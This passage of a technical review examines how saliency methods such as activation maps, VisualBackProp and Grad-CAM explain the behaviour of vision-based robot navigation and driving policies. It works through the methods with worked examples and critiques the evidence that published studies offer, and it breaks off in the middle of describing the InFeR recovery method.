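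None of these networks steers a robot, and a steering policy requires different information, particularly in its last layers. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five images and measured how much the activity in each layer changed. Small transformations had a dramatic effect on the first layer and a smaller one near the top. That suits a classifier, which should give a dog the same label wherever it appears in the image. But a robot has to turn different ways for obstacles on the left and right, so a policy benefits from position information that a classifier can discard. We can therefore expect early edge filters to carry over from classifiers to policies more reliably than the "whole objects" of the fifth layer.

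### Testing depth through behaviour

*Deep Visual Navigation under Partial Observability* (Ai, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same research group, provides measured evidence. It describes DECISION, a controller for the four-legged robot Spot. DECISION has a small convolutional network with memory layers at three depths. These combine the current feature maps with information from earlier frames, so the robot can take account of things that have left the camera's view. Ai and colleagues expected early memory to help with movement, which needs fine spatial detail, and late memory to help with recognising what is happening, such as whether a door is opening or closing.

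They tested this on three tasks. In the first, the robot walked along a corridor while a person kept stepping in its way. In the second, it had to get round five baskets, each of which left the camera's view when the robot came within 60 centimetres. In the third, it had to enter a lift, turn round, wait for the doors to close and leave when they opened again. The table gives the percentage of runs without error and, in brackets, the percentage of steps the robot completed.

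| Memory layers | Pedestrian | Baskets | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (60.7) | 0 (58) | 0 (38) |
| First depth only | 0 (84.6) | 0 (58) | 20 (60) |
| Third depth only | 0 (84.8) | 10 (72) | 70 (88) |
| Three, all after the convolutions | 0 (90.1) | 20 (88) | 0 (83) |
| All three depths | 90 (98.8) | 90 (98) | 90 (95) |

The fairest comparison of depth is between the second and third rows, since both controllers have one memory layer. Late memory worked much better in the lift and somewhat better with the baskets, so the two depths must carry different information. They performed almost equally on the pedestrian task, which doesn't support the idea that early memory is especially suited to movement. The full controller did far better than either, but it also has three times as many memory layers. The fourth row partly controls for this because its controller also has three memory layers,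 though they store a condensed list of numbers instead of feature maps.

All the success rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per task. That many runs can separate 0% from 90%, but the smaller gaps remain uncertain. The experiment removed memory and left the convolutional layers in place, so it shows that remembering features from several depths helps the robot, but not what those features respond to or whether a highlighted wall line affected the steering.

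In a larger comparison, *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) froze the weights of networks trained on ordinary photographs and trained policies on the output of the third, fourth or fifth layer. To keep the comparison fair, they compressed the earlier layers' output to the size of the last one's. Later layers gave higher success rates for navigation in simulated homes, while earlier layers did better for fine motor tasks, such as turning a pen in a robotic hand.

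Parisi and colleagues suggest that navigation requires understanding what is in the scene, such as whether there is a wall ahead. Another explanation is that their task required recognition, which the later layers had learned to support. The simulated robot had to find a place shown in a photograph, so it had to recognise places as well as avoid walls. A policy that only has to stay in the middle of a corridor might benefit more from early layers.

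Recent work on robot arms also finds useful information in early layers. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that takes images and a written instruction, and a separate module that reads the transformer's layers and produces the movements. The robot succeeded in 95.3% of simulated tasks when the module read 28 layers spread across all 40, and in 92.5% when it read only the last 28. They then replaced what the module read from one layer with the same layer's contents from a different scene and task. The error in the predicted movement increased most when they replaced any of roughly the first ten layers. Random noise of a matching size barely changed the error, so the increase came from the replaced content rather than from disturbance alone. No one has reported a comparable swap for Intention-Net's wall lines.

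The most useful depth also depends on how the rest of the policy uses the features. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of condensing a feature map into a short list of numbers for controlling a robot arm. Existing methods, including plain averaging, worked best on late stages. Their own method, which learns to select a few positions based on the arm's state, worked best on the first two stages. Averaging can remove precise position information that a layer holds, so the policy never uses it.

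### Maps from newer navigation policies

In *Narrate2Nav*, Payandeh, Pokhrel and colleagues (2025) compared maps from the last layer of their policy's image network with those from GNM, ViNT and NoMaD, three widely used navigation policies. Their policy was trained with written descriptions of each scene, including what nearby people were doing, but needs only camera images and a goal position to drive. The comparison used one outdoor and one indoor scene where the robot should have stopped for people. The Narrate2Nav maps highlighted the people in the way. The other policies' maps were "less interpretable" and often highlighted the whole scene or irrelevant parts of it, and those policies planned paths that ran into the people.

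Payandeh and colleagues attribute the collisions to the poor maps and the better map to the written descriptions, but two scenes can't establish either claim. The policies differ in their training data and image networks, so their last layers aren't directly comparable. According to Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, GNM uses a MobileNetV2, and ViNT and NoMaD use an EfficientNet-B0. Narrate2Nav uses a ResNet-50. A version of Narrate2Nav trained without the text would have made a better comparison. Payandeh and colleagues trained one, which had an average path error of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the version trained with text, but they didn't include it in the comparison of maps.

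Road tests of these policies also weaken the link between a focused map and good driving. Narrate2Nav reached its goal in 8.5 runs out of 10 on average, compared with about 6 for the other policies. In narrow passageways, however, it succeeded in only 4 runs out of 10, while the three policies with diffuse maps succeeded in 8 to 10.

Guerrier and colleagues tested GNM, ViNT, NoMaD and two other policies on real robots and found frequent collisions with door frames, desks, chairs and pillars. They take this as a sign of "limited geometric understanding", which would fit the diffuse maps. But in a short, straight corridor, GNM and ViNT succeeded in all three runs, while NoMaD failed despite having the same type of image network as ViNT. Guerrier and colleagues also note that the training data may contain too few examples of collisions and recoveries. A policy could collide for that reason even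 if its image network represented the obstacles well.

*FOCUS* (2026) uses similar maps more cautiously. It averages the channels of an intermediate layer in a robot arm's image network to check that activity stays on the gripper, the object and the drawer after a change in training. It states that the maps are not meant as a formal explanation of the policy's behaviour.

Floor boundaries show up more clearly in the attention maps of a navigation transformer from September 2026 (Li, Romero and colleagues, *Visual Navigation Transformer with Pose Attention*). Its planner receives a set of depth images, which record distance instead of colour, from an earlier tour of the building. A learned component condenses each image into a single list of numbers by taking a weighted mix of 256 small patches, and the maps show these weights. In a hallway, the weight was concentrated on two open doorways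 and on the floor just in front of a wall corner. In an open area, it spread over the floor and peaked at the foot of a staircase. Li and colleagues suggest that the component picks out doorways and the boundaries between free space and obstacles.

They base this on two frames, so it too is anecdotal. Unlike Intention-Net's maps, which show the size of activations, these maps show attention weights. The planner chooses each action from the stored images, the robot's position and the goal, without using the robot's current view. The maps therefore show which parts of a stored image went into its summary, and a later part of the network determines how much the planner uses that summary. Li and colleagues also measured the effect of the image content as a whole. The planner succeeded in 93.3% of test runs with the stored images' content and in 66.4% with only their positions. They didn't measure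 how much of that difference comes from the doorways or the floor boundaries.

One result on obstacle edges goes beyond single frames. *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* (2025) examined drone policies trained to fly through tunnels with obstacles. On average, attention was highest at the edges of nearby obstacles. This held in each of four separately trained policies, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. These policies have a single convolutional layer, so a preference for edges doesn't require a deep network, but we can't use the result to compare early and late layers.

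In transformers, the order can be reversed. Any layer of a transformer can draw on the whole image, whereas the first layers of a convolutional network are confined to small patches. *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (2025) shows attention maps from a model that follows written directions by choosing a point in the camera image to drive towards. The model's shallow layers attended to objects and the layout of the scene, and its deeper layers focused increasingly on the area around the chosen point. This evidence again comes from example pictures, but it is a reason not to assume that a late-layer map from a transformer shows the same kind of thing as one from Intention-Net.

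## How does VisualBackProp combine all layers into one picture?

Overlays of early layers place edges precisely but mark nearly all of them, while those of late layers are more selective but much coarser. VisualBackProp multiplies the averaged maps of all convolutional layers, so a fine edge stays in the picture only where the deeper layers also responded. Bojarski and colleagues developed it at NVIDIA in 2016 as a debugging tool for steering networks. They assume that deeper feature maps contain less irrelevant information. The method carries activations rather than gradients back towards the image and never uses the steering output.

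### The procedure

VisualBackProp needs only the activations from the ordinary forward pass:

1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps after the ReLU. This leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the layer below it.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, cell by cell, by the averaged map of that lower layer. The product is an intermediate mask.
4. Enlarge the mask and multiply again, one layer at a time, down to the input.
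5. Rescale the final mask to run from 0 to 1.

VisualBackProp enlarges the map with the deconvnet's filtering step, in which overlapping contributions add up, but sets every weight to 1 and every bias to 0. The step uses the same filter size and stride as the convolution that produced the map.

Take a one-dimensional network with two layers, where the deeper layer has a filter 2 cells wide and a stride of 2. Suppose the deep average is [0, 2] and the shallow average is [1, 3, 1, 0]. Enlarging the deep average gives [0, 0, 2, 2], and the product is

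$$[0,\,0,\,2,\,2] \times [1,\,3,\,1,\,0] = [0,\,0,\,2,\,0].$$

The strongest edge in the shallow layer, with a value of 3, disappears because the deep average is zero there, while a weaker edge survives. The last position stays dark despite the deep activation above it because the shallow layer has no activation there.

This way of enlarging avoids the sideways shift that ordinary resizing causes in PilotNet, but it adds a repeating pattern. With filters 5 cells wide and a stride of 2, the cells in a row are covered alternately by three and two filter positions. In two dimensions, a uniform map therefore comes out with values in the ratio 9:6:4, and its values drop near the borders, where fewer filter positions overlap.

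Repeated multiplication also exaggerates differences. If one region is twice as active as another in all five of PilotNet's convolutional layers, it ends up 32 times as bright. In a network with ten such layers it would be 1,024 times as bright, and the other region would look black.

The method is fast because it merges the channels first. For PilotNet, averaging and enlarging take roughly 200,000 additions, compared with the 27 million connections in a forward pass.

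### What the theory supports

Bojarski and colleagues define how much a pixel contributes to the last convolutional layer, and argue that VisualBackProp approximates this quantity. Their definition follows every path from the pixel to the last layer, passing through one cell in each layer on the way. The contribution of pixel $X$ is

$$\phi(X) = \gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} \frac{a_e}{a_e + b_e}\, w_e,$$

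where $\gamma(X)$ is the pixel's value, $P$ runs over the paths and $e$ over the connections on a path. Each connection has a weight $w_e$, and the cell at its upper end has activation $a_e$ and bias $b_e$. The bias here is a threshold that the cell subtracts from its weighted input, so the fraction is the share of the input that gets past the threshold. Without biases the fraction is 1 for every active cell, and $\phi(X)$ is simply the pixel's value times the gradient of the last layer's summed activations.

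VisualBackProp computes something else:

$$\phi_{\text{VBP}}(X) = c\,\gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} a_e,$$

where $c$ is the same for all pixels. The weights have dropped out, including their signs. They still influence the activations, but the mask no longer registers whether one cell raised or lowered the next.

In a made-up network without biases, pixel X has a value of 2 and feeds two cells, A and B, while pixel Y has a value of 3 and feeds a cell C. All three weights are 1. A deeper cell computes A − B + C, which is 2 − 2 + 3 = 3. The two paths from X cancel, so its true contribution is 0, while Y contributes 3. VisualBackProp's formula gives X a score of 2 × (2 × 3 + 2 × 3) = 24 and Y a score of 3 × (3 × 3) = 27. After rescaling, X is 89% as bright as Y despite contributing nothing.

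Bojarski and colleagues argue that the approximation is reasonable for small filters because each cell then connects to few others, so there are few paths and the missing factor, $w_e/(a_e + b_e)$, makes little difference. But by their own count, a cell in one layer connects to $m \times r \times f$ cells in the next, where $m \times r$ is the filter size and $f$ is the number of channels, which makes the total large even when the filters are small. One of the networks in their driving tests has ten convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and between 32 and 128 channels. Multiplying the connections across layers gives about $10^{24}$ paths per pixel on average. If the ReLUs set half the cells in every layer to zero, about $10^{21}$ would remain.

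A small number of paths would not be enough either. Two pixels with one path each can have weights that differ greatly in size or have opposite signs, and VisualBackProp does not account for the difference. Bojarski and colleagues suggest that the two quantities might rank pixels in nearly the same order, but they leave that question to future work, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

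### The missing fully connected layers

Even the exact contribution formula stops at the last convolutional layer, so changes after that layer don't affect the mask. Reversing the sign of the network's final output would make the car steer the wrong way at every bend, but the mask would be identical. Randomising all the fully connected weights wouldn't change the mask either.

*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (Kobayashi and Enomoto, 2021) reports two problems with using VisualBackProp on an electric wheelchair that learned to drive round a course and halt at a stop sign. The method ignores the fully connected layers, whose features contribute more directly to the command. Noise in the camera image can also produce extreme activations, which then dominate the mask.

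To limit extreme values, they rescaled every layer's averaged map to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying. This presumably helps because subtracting a map's smallest value sets its weakest cells to zero. Dividing by the largest value can't help, because the final rescaling cancels any constant factor. To include the fully connected layers, they carried activations back through only the largest 10% of the weights, treating these as 1 and the rest as 0.

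Kobayashi and Enomoto compared the versions on one frame in which the wheelchair had stopped. The original mask was blurred over most of the image. Rescaling made the stop sign stand out, and adding the fully connected layers narrowed the highlight on a shelf to some objects in the shelf's upper right. This narrowing is hard to interpret, because the last convolutional layer in the wheelchair's network has 128 channels with only one cell each. Its averaged map is therefore a single number, which can brighten or darken the whole mask but can't move a highlight. The correction must have kept some information about individual channels, but they don't explain how.

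The comparison of two wheelchair policies is easier to interpret. One policy, trained by ordinary imitation, missed the stop sign, and its mask stayed on the shelf. The other, trained with a method that gives less weight to bad demonstrations, stopped at the line, and its mask was brightest on the sign. The masks match the behaviour in both cases, although the sign and the shelf are also among the most conspicuous things in view.

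### The driving tests

Bojarski and colleagues tested VisualBackProp on 210,000 greyscale road images from the online education company Udacity. They used 190,000 of the images to train two networks to predict the steering wheel angle, and the rest for testing. One network received images covering about twice as much of the scene vertically as the other's.

Bojarski and colleagues compared VisualBackProp with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back layer by layer, dividing each cell's share among the cells that fed it so that the total is conserved. VisualBackProp averaged 2.0 milliseconds per mask and LRP averaged 24.6. Because LRP starts from the prediction, it takes the fully connected layers into account, so close agreement between the two would be some support for VisualBackProp. Bojarski and colleagues call the masks very similar, but they judged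 this by eye. They say no standard measure exists, although they cite a study that had already compared LRP with other methods by disturbing parts of the image.

They also followed one image through training, from a tenth of the way through the first pass over the data to the end of the 32nd pass. The mask gradually settled on the lane markings. In another example, the left lane marking disappeared between two consecutive frames, and the highlight moved to the right lane marking. Where shadows crossed the road, the mask highlighted only the parts of the lane markings between the shadows.

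The masks left out horizontal road markings, and Bojarski and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to ignore them. The masks directly show only that the product of the averages was low there. One channel could still have responded strongly to the markings, because averaging over as many as 128 channels would hide its response.

In one sharp turn the prediction was off by about 21 degrees, and the mask highlighted what Bojarski and colleagues call a low-quality cue. A handful of selected frames can't establish the correlation they describe between poor cues and large errors. In three other frames the mask highlighted cars instead of lane markings, with errors of 0.7 to 7.7 degrees.

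Bojarski and colleagues applied the same algorithm to PilotNet in 2017 and showed its output live on a monitor in their test car. The masks highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars, and on roads without markings they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the team knew, the training data contained no vehicles of that kind. The team supported the masks with the pixel-shift test, which is stronger evidence than their appearance.

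### Where the vertical position comes from

In the Udacity network with the narrower vertical view, the last convolutional map has one row of 17 cells. Each cell's receptive field is 125 pixels high, in an image 135 pixels high. The map can therefore show only vertical stripes, like PilotNet's last map.

When VisualBackProp enlarges the deepest layer's single row, it copies each value to all three rows of the layer below, the ninth. All the vertical detail in the finished mask therefore comes from the ninth layer and shallower ones. If a lane marking and the edge of a shadow fall in the same columns, only the averages in those layers determine which is brighter, even though the method assumes that the deepest layer holds the most relevant information.

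### Adding the shallow edges back

*Deep Steering* (Chi and Mu, 2017) changes the multiplication step for a network that steers from 15 consecutive frames. After each multiplication, it adds the lower layer's averaged map back to the product. In the one-dimensional example, this turns [0, 0, 2, 0] into [1, 3, 3, 0], so the strong edge from the shallow layer reappears and is as bright as the edge that is active in both layers.

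Chi and Mu's pictures highlight lane markings, nearby cars and, in one scene, the silhouette of a valley. Because the layers are added together, a skyline can appear in the mask just because it is a sharp edge, even if no deeper layer responds to it. The upper part of the image did carry useful information. When Chi and Mu cropped away the top 200 of the 480 rows and retrained the network, its steering error rose from 0.065 to 0.107 on their scale. The network plausibly used the distant scenery, but this result doesn't show whether it used the silhouette in particular.

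### Masks as input to other networks

Two groups have used the masks as data for a second network, which tests them more objectively than inspecting them by eye. In *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) tried to detect scenes unlike those in a steering network's training data. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on masks from Udacity road images. They treated a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar scene.

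Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Reconstructions of new Udacity masks had an average SSIM of about 0.7, while those of masks from an indoor model-car track scored close to 0, and the system flagged all the indoor test images as unfamiliar. Masks also separated the two places better than raw images did when both used a plain pixel-by-pixel error. The masks evidently remove a lot of irrelevant detail. But a road and an indoor track contain different edges, so a mask could distinguish them without showing what the steering depends on.

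Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, came closer to testing whether poor masks coincide with large errors. They trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from either its masks or the camera images, and counted how many errors above five degrees the second network detected.

| Steering wheel angle | Caught from masks | Caught from camera images |
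|---|---|---|
| 0–30 degrees | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60 degrees | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90 degrees | 68% | 68% |

The masks helped a good deal on gentle bends but not at all on sharp ones. However, Mohseni and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, and a network that raises more alarms will catch more errors regardless of its input. So the masks may contain information about when PilotNet fails, but we can't tell from the table how much they improve on the images.

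### Masks under image noise

Recent studies use VisualBackProp to compare whole networks. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) trained lane-keeping networks that pass convolutional features to a small recurrent network that retains information from earlier frames. They added random noise to the camera images and used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how much each mask changed. Their version of VisualBackProp takes the absolute value of the mask as a last step because standardising the images produces negative pixel values.

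*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, February 2026) extended the comparison to nine types of recurrent network with 19 neurons each. The paper also used VisualBackProp, on 1,600 pairs of clean and noisy images. The masks changed least in networks with two kinds of input-dependent timing, which Farsang and Grosu modelled on biological neurons. They take this as a sign of more robust attention and as evidence that these networks are easier to interpret.

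The masks cover only the convolutional part, which has the same design in all nine networks. Its weights differ because the training signal reaches it through different recurrent parts, so the comparison measures an effect of the recurrent design, but only indirectly. The masks don't show how each recurrent network uses the features. A stable mask could also be a bad one, because a mask that always marked the same strip of horizon would score close to 1 whatever was on the road.

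Farsang and Grosu don't compare mask stability with driving performance in noise, which would help show whether networks with stable masks also drive better. In the 2024 study's driving tests, four of the five networks stayed on the simulated road under the weaker noise, and the fifth left it in winter even without noise.

Work on robot arms also suggests that a policy with a sensible-looking map isn't necessarily robust. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) compared saliency maps from policies with and without memory of earlier observations. The policies with memory coped better with changed backgrounds, even though their maps looked less sensible to people than those from the policy without memory.

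### The same mask for different actions

Some newer driving research uses methods that start from the output. *TuringPAI* (November 2026), a paper on driving models with seven camera views, explains the planned path with Integrated Gradients. This method adds up gradients as the input changes step by step from a baseline to the real images.

VisualBackProp doesn't use the network's output, so its masks can fail to distinguish one action from another. In *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*, Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022) trained a household robot to choose between driving forward, turning left and turning right, then averaged the VisualBackProp masks for each action. All three averages were brightest near the centre of the image, with no significant difference between them.

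Maruyama and colleagues also attached an extra branch to the finished network and trained the branch to predict the robot's chosen action. The branch's maps shifted in the direction the robot was turning. But the branch has its own convolutional layers, so its maps show which parts of the image the branch used to predict the action, and the robot's own network may have relied on something else.

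## How can a picture be tied to the action the robot chose?

Intention-Net's activation maps can't show why the robot turned left rather than right at a junction, because the instruction is combined with the camera features only after the last convolutional layer. A picture that explains the choice has to include the part of the network between the feature maps and the command, usually by using Grad-CAM.

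### Where left and right come apart

In the DLM-net, the version of Intention-Net with four possible instructions, Gao and colleagues pass the camera features and the instruction through one linear layer. This layer computes a speed and a steering angle for all four instructions at once, and the network then selects the pair that matches the current instruction. Let $F_k$ be the average of channel $k$ over the last feature map. The steering angle for instruction $g$ is then

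$$\theta_g = c_g + \sum_k w_{g,k}\,F_k,$$

where $w_{g,k}$ are the layer's weights and $c_g$ collects everything that doesn't come from the camera. The averages $F_k$ are the same for every instruction, but the weights are not. A channel that responds to an opening on the left could have a large weight for left turns and almost none for right turns, so a map that uses the weights can differ between the two.

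This doesn't work for the LPE-net, which receives its instruction as a small picture of the route. It has only one set of output weights, so its steering angle is $\theta = c + \sum_k w_k F_k$, and the route picture affects only $c$. A given camera frame therefore shifts the steering by the same amount whether the route goes left or right, and even a map that uses the weights will be identical for both. Explaining a left turn in this network would require a map of the route picture, which passes through its own copy of the ResNet.

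### How Grad-CAM works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed the method for image classifiers. It starts from one output $y$, such as the score for "cat", and one convolutional layer with feature maps $A^k$. The first step gives each channel a weight, which is the average gradient of the output over all $Z$ positions in the channel's map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

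The second step adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

Bilinear interpolation then stretches the result to the size of the image. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but no retraining. It works for any number that the network computes by differentiable steps, including a steering angle.

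If the DLM-net averages each final feature map over its positions, as a standard ResNet-50 does, then $\alpha_k = w_{g,k}/Z$. Before the ReLU, the map then divides the camera's whole contribution to the angle, $\sum_k w_{g,k}F_k$, exactly among the 49 cells of the last layer. It doesn't divide the contribution among pixels, because each cell can depend on the entire image. Where several layers with ReLUs follow the convolutions, as in PilotNet, the weights are only a linear approximation of what those layers do near the current frame.

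Grad-CAM can also produce a map for an output to which the network gives very low probability. Selvaraju and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a cat and a dog until a classifier gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The maps for "cat" and "dog" still marked the right animals, although the classifier gave the dog a probability of only about $10^{-20}$. They present this as robustness to the noise. For a robot, Grad-CAM could therefore produce a sensible-looking map for "turn left" even when the policy gives that action almost no probability.

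### Two maps for one steering angle

The final ReLU makes sense for a classifier, because negative totals probably belong to other categories in the picture. Without it, Selvaraju and colleagues' method failed to locate the object in about 75% of images, compared with about 60% with it. When the output is a steering angle, however, a negative total is evidence for steering the other way, and the ReLU discards that evidence.

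The solution is to make two maps, one from the gradients and one from the same gradients with their signs reversed. Selvaraju and colleagues use this reversal to find regions that count against a category. Suppose positive angles turn the robot right, and a layer has two channels and two cells, with one cell on each side of the image. The first channel has a weight of 0.5 and the second has a weight of −0.4.

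| | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Plain average of the channels | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | −1.2 | 1 |
| Map for increasing the angle | 0 | 1 |
| Map for decreasing the angle | 1.2 | 0 |

The plain average is brightest on the left but doesn't show direction. The two Grad-CAM maps show that the left side of the image pushes the robot left and the right side pushes it right. The weighted sum totals −0.2, so the two pushes nearly cancel. A robot that drives almost straight may be responding to two strong features or to none, and only the pair of maps can distinguish these cases. Both maps need the same colour scale, because separate scales would show 1.2 and 1 as the same red.

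Taking absolute values of the gradients would destroy this information. In the classifier tests it slightly reduced the location error, to about 58%, but Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most of the test images contain only one category. That result may not apply to a corridor, which nearly always has a wall on each side.

Averaging the gradients over positions causes another problem for steering. A PilotNet channel might respond to obstacles, for example. An obstacle on the left should raise the angle and one on the right should lower it, so the gradients might be +1 in the left cell and −1 in the right cell. Their average is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight. An obstacle with an activation of 2 in the left cell disappears from both maps, though it adds 2 to the output. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels would keep it. The problem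 doesn't arise in the DLM-net, where averaging the feature maps makes the gradient the same in every cell of a channel.

### Other scores for other kinds of action

When a policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, Grad-CAM can also start from an action's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the policy gives to that action. In *Perception Stitching*, Jian, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this for a robot arm, replacing the category score with the log-likelihood of the action recorded in the training data.

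This seemingly small change alters what the map explains. Take a policy whose distribution is a single bell curve with centre $\mu$ and fixed width $\sigma$. For a recorded action $a$, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\frac{\partial\, \ell(a)}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

If the recorded steering angle is 10 degrees and the policy predicts 8, the map shows what would raise the predicted angle. If the policy predicts 12, the map shows what would lower it, and if the policy predicts 10, the map is blank. The map therefore shows what would bring the policy closer to the demonstration, not why the policy chose its own action. Jian and colleagues' policy uses a mixture of several bell curves, which complicates the formula, but the score still measures agreement with a recorded action.

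### The choice of layer

Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that this layer is the best compromise because its channels respond to whole parts of objects and it still has a spatial grid, which the fully connected layers lose. Their maps located objects progressively worse as they moved to shallower layers. A channel that responds to short vertical edges may contribute to many different decisions at different places in the image, but Grad-CAM gives each channel only one weight for the whole image.

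The drawback is low resolution. The classifiers in their tests had final grids of 14 × 14 cells, and when they used the maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the outlines missed thin bicycles, which they suspect was due to the coarse grid. Intention-Net's last grid is coarser still, at 7 × 7, and PilotNet's has only one row. A Grad-CAM map from PilotNet's last layer can show which columns of the image push the car left or right, but not whether the cause is a lane marking or a car further up in the same columns. PilotNet's third layer has five rows and the same 8-pixel spacing, so it may be a better choice despite its simpler features.

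Selvaraju and colleagues propose Guided Grad-CAM for finer detail. It multiplies the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation, so the coarse map selects a region and guided backpropagation fills in the lines. But guided backpropagation drops negative signals and largely redraws the image, and Guided Grad-CAM has the same weakness. A sharp wall line in the result could be there only because it is a strong edge inside a highlighted cell.

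Selvaraju and colleagues also covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting changes in the classifier's score with each method's map. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM matched the effect of covering patches better than guided backpropagation did, but still only weakly.

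### Comparing good and poor policies

If maps reveal how a policy chooses, they should help an engineer tell a good policy from a bad one. Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* with a simulated drone. At each step the drone went left, forward or right, and it earned a reward for each cube it reached. The policies learned by trial and error. One collected nearly all the cubes, one had trained too briefly to learn anything, and one had settled on going only forward or right.

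Luo and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the probability of each of the drone's three actions. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a feature that raises the scores of all three actions equally leaves the probabilities unchanged and doesn't appear in the map. A map computed from the raw score for "right" would include that feature, so the probability is more useful for explaining why the drone went right instead of left.

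In one frame where the good policy strongly favoured going right, the nearest cube was brightest, followed by the next nearest. The maps of the forward-and-right policy emphasised the horizon, and its map for "left" showed no response to a cube on the left. Its colours also looked inverted compared with those of the good policy, which Luo and colleagues call odd. One possible reason is that the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Scaling each map to its own maximum would then magnify the remaining small values.

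These are a few frames from policies whose faults Luo and colleagues already knew. The missing left turns were also obvious from the drone's actions. Showing that maps help with diagnosis would require someone who didn't know which policy was which to identify the faulty one from the maps.

Selvaraju and colleagues ran a test of this kind with classifiers. They showed 54 online workers maps from two networks that had both labelled an image correctly, and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The workers favoured the more accurate network by an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. Most of the preference therefore didn't depend on what Grad-CAM adds, and the workers may have been judging how clear the pictures were.

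Researchers still use maps to explain why their own system does better. Jian and colleagues combined parts of two policies into a new one for lifting a cube. It succeeded in 93% of simulated attempts when the camera position was changed, against 36% for an earlier method. In an example from the hand camera, its map covered the cube, while the other policy's map covered the table. They conclude that the better policy succeeds because it attends to the crucial regions, but a policy that fails for some other reason will also soon reach situations where its map looks strange.

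*Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (Nye, Triest and colleagues, 2026) makes a less even comparison. Its networks use an overhead map of the terrain to predict how an off-road vehicle will move. The paper compares a baseline network's activations, which fall on irrelevant parts of the terrain, with the places where the proposed network reads the map, which follow the vehicle's predicted path. But the proposed network is built to read the map under the predicted tyre tracks, so its picture would look sensible even if what it read there had no effect on its predictions. Its lower prediction error is better evidence for the design.

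### Maps that move with the goal

The household robot of Maruyama and colleagues takes in its goal at an earlier stage of the network than Intention-Net does. A planner breaks the route into sub-goals. The network turns the angle and distance of the nearest sub-goal into extra maps and stacks them with the feature maps at the convolutional layers. Later activations can therefore depend on the goal as well as the image.

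The attention branch, which Maruyama and colleagues trained to predict the finished network's actions, uses this. Its last convolutional layer has one channel for each of the three actions, and the map is the average of these channels. Each frame and goal therefore has a single map, which mixes evidence for all three actions.

One test of the goal's effect kept the image fixed and the sub-goal 1 metre away, and changed only the sub-goal's angle. In one example, the map highlighted furniture on the right when the sub-goal was 45 degrees to the right, and furniture on the left when it was 45 degrees to the left. When the sub-goal was straight ahead, the map looked like an average of the two. Intention-Net's activation maps can't pass this test, in which only the goal can have moved the highlight because the image didn't change.

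Maruyama and colleagues attribute the result to the network checking for obstacles in the direction of travel, but there is a simpler explanation. The robot usually turns towards its sub-goal, so a branch that learns to predict the turn could do well by responding mainly to the side where the sub-goal lies. Its map would then shift with the sub-goal even if the furniture had little influence on the robot's choice. Changing the furniture while keeping the sub-goal fixed would distinguish the two explanations.

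The input also limits what the maps can highlight. For this part of the work, the robot's network received images that used only three colours, one each for furniture, wall and floor. Maruyama and colleagues chose these images because a policy trained on them in simulation reached its goal in 8 of 10 real trials, compared with 1 of 10 for ordinary camera images. The highlights on furniture and on the boundary between wall and floor are easy to read, but these images contain little else that the maps could highlight.

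### A heat map that chooses the next move

In most of this work a person looks at the map, but in *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) the robot uses it to recover from failures. Wang, Loo and Hsu reason that policies trained by imitation usually learn only from successful runs, so failures tend to occur in scenes unlike any in the training data. InFeR detects such scenes, finds the part of the image responsible and moves the robot away from it, without any examples of failure or recovery.

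The method retrains the policy with two small added layers. Instead of a fixed list of numbers, the image encoder now produces a mean and a spread for each number in the list. Training rewards the policy for reproducing the demonstrated action and penalises it for moving these distributions away from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The penalty for one number with mean $m$ and spread $s$ is

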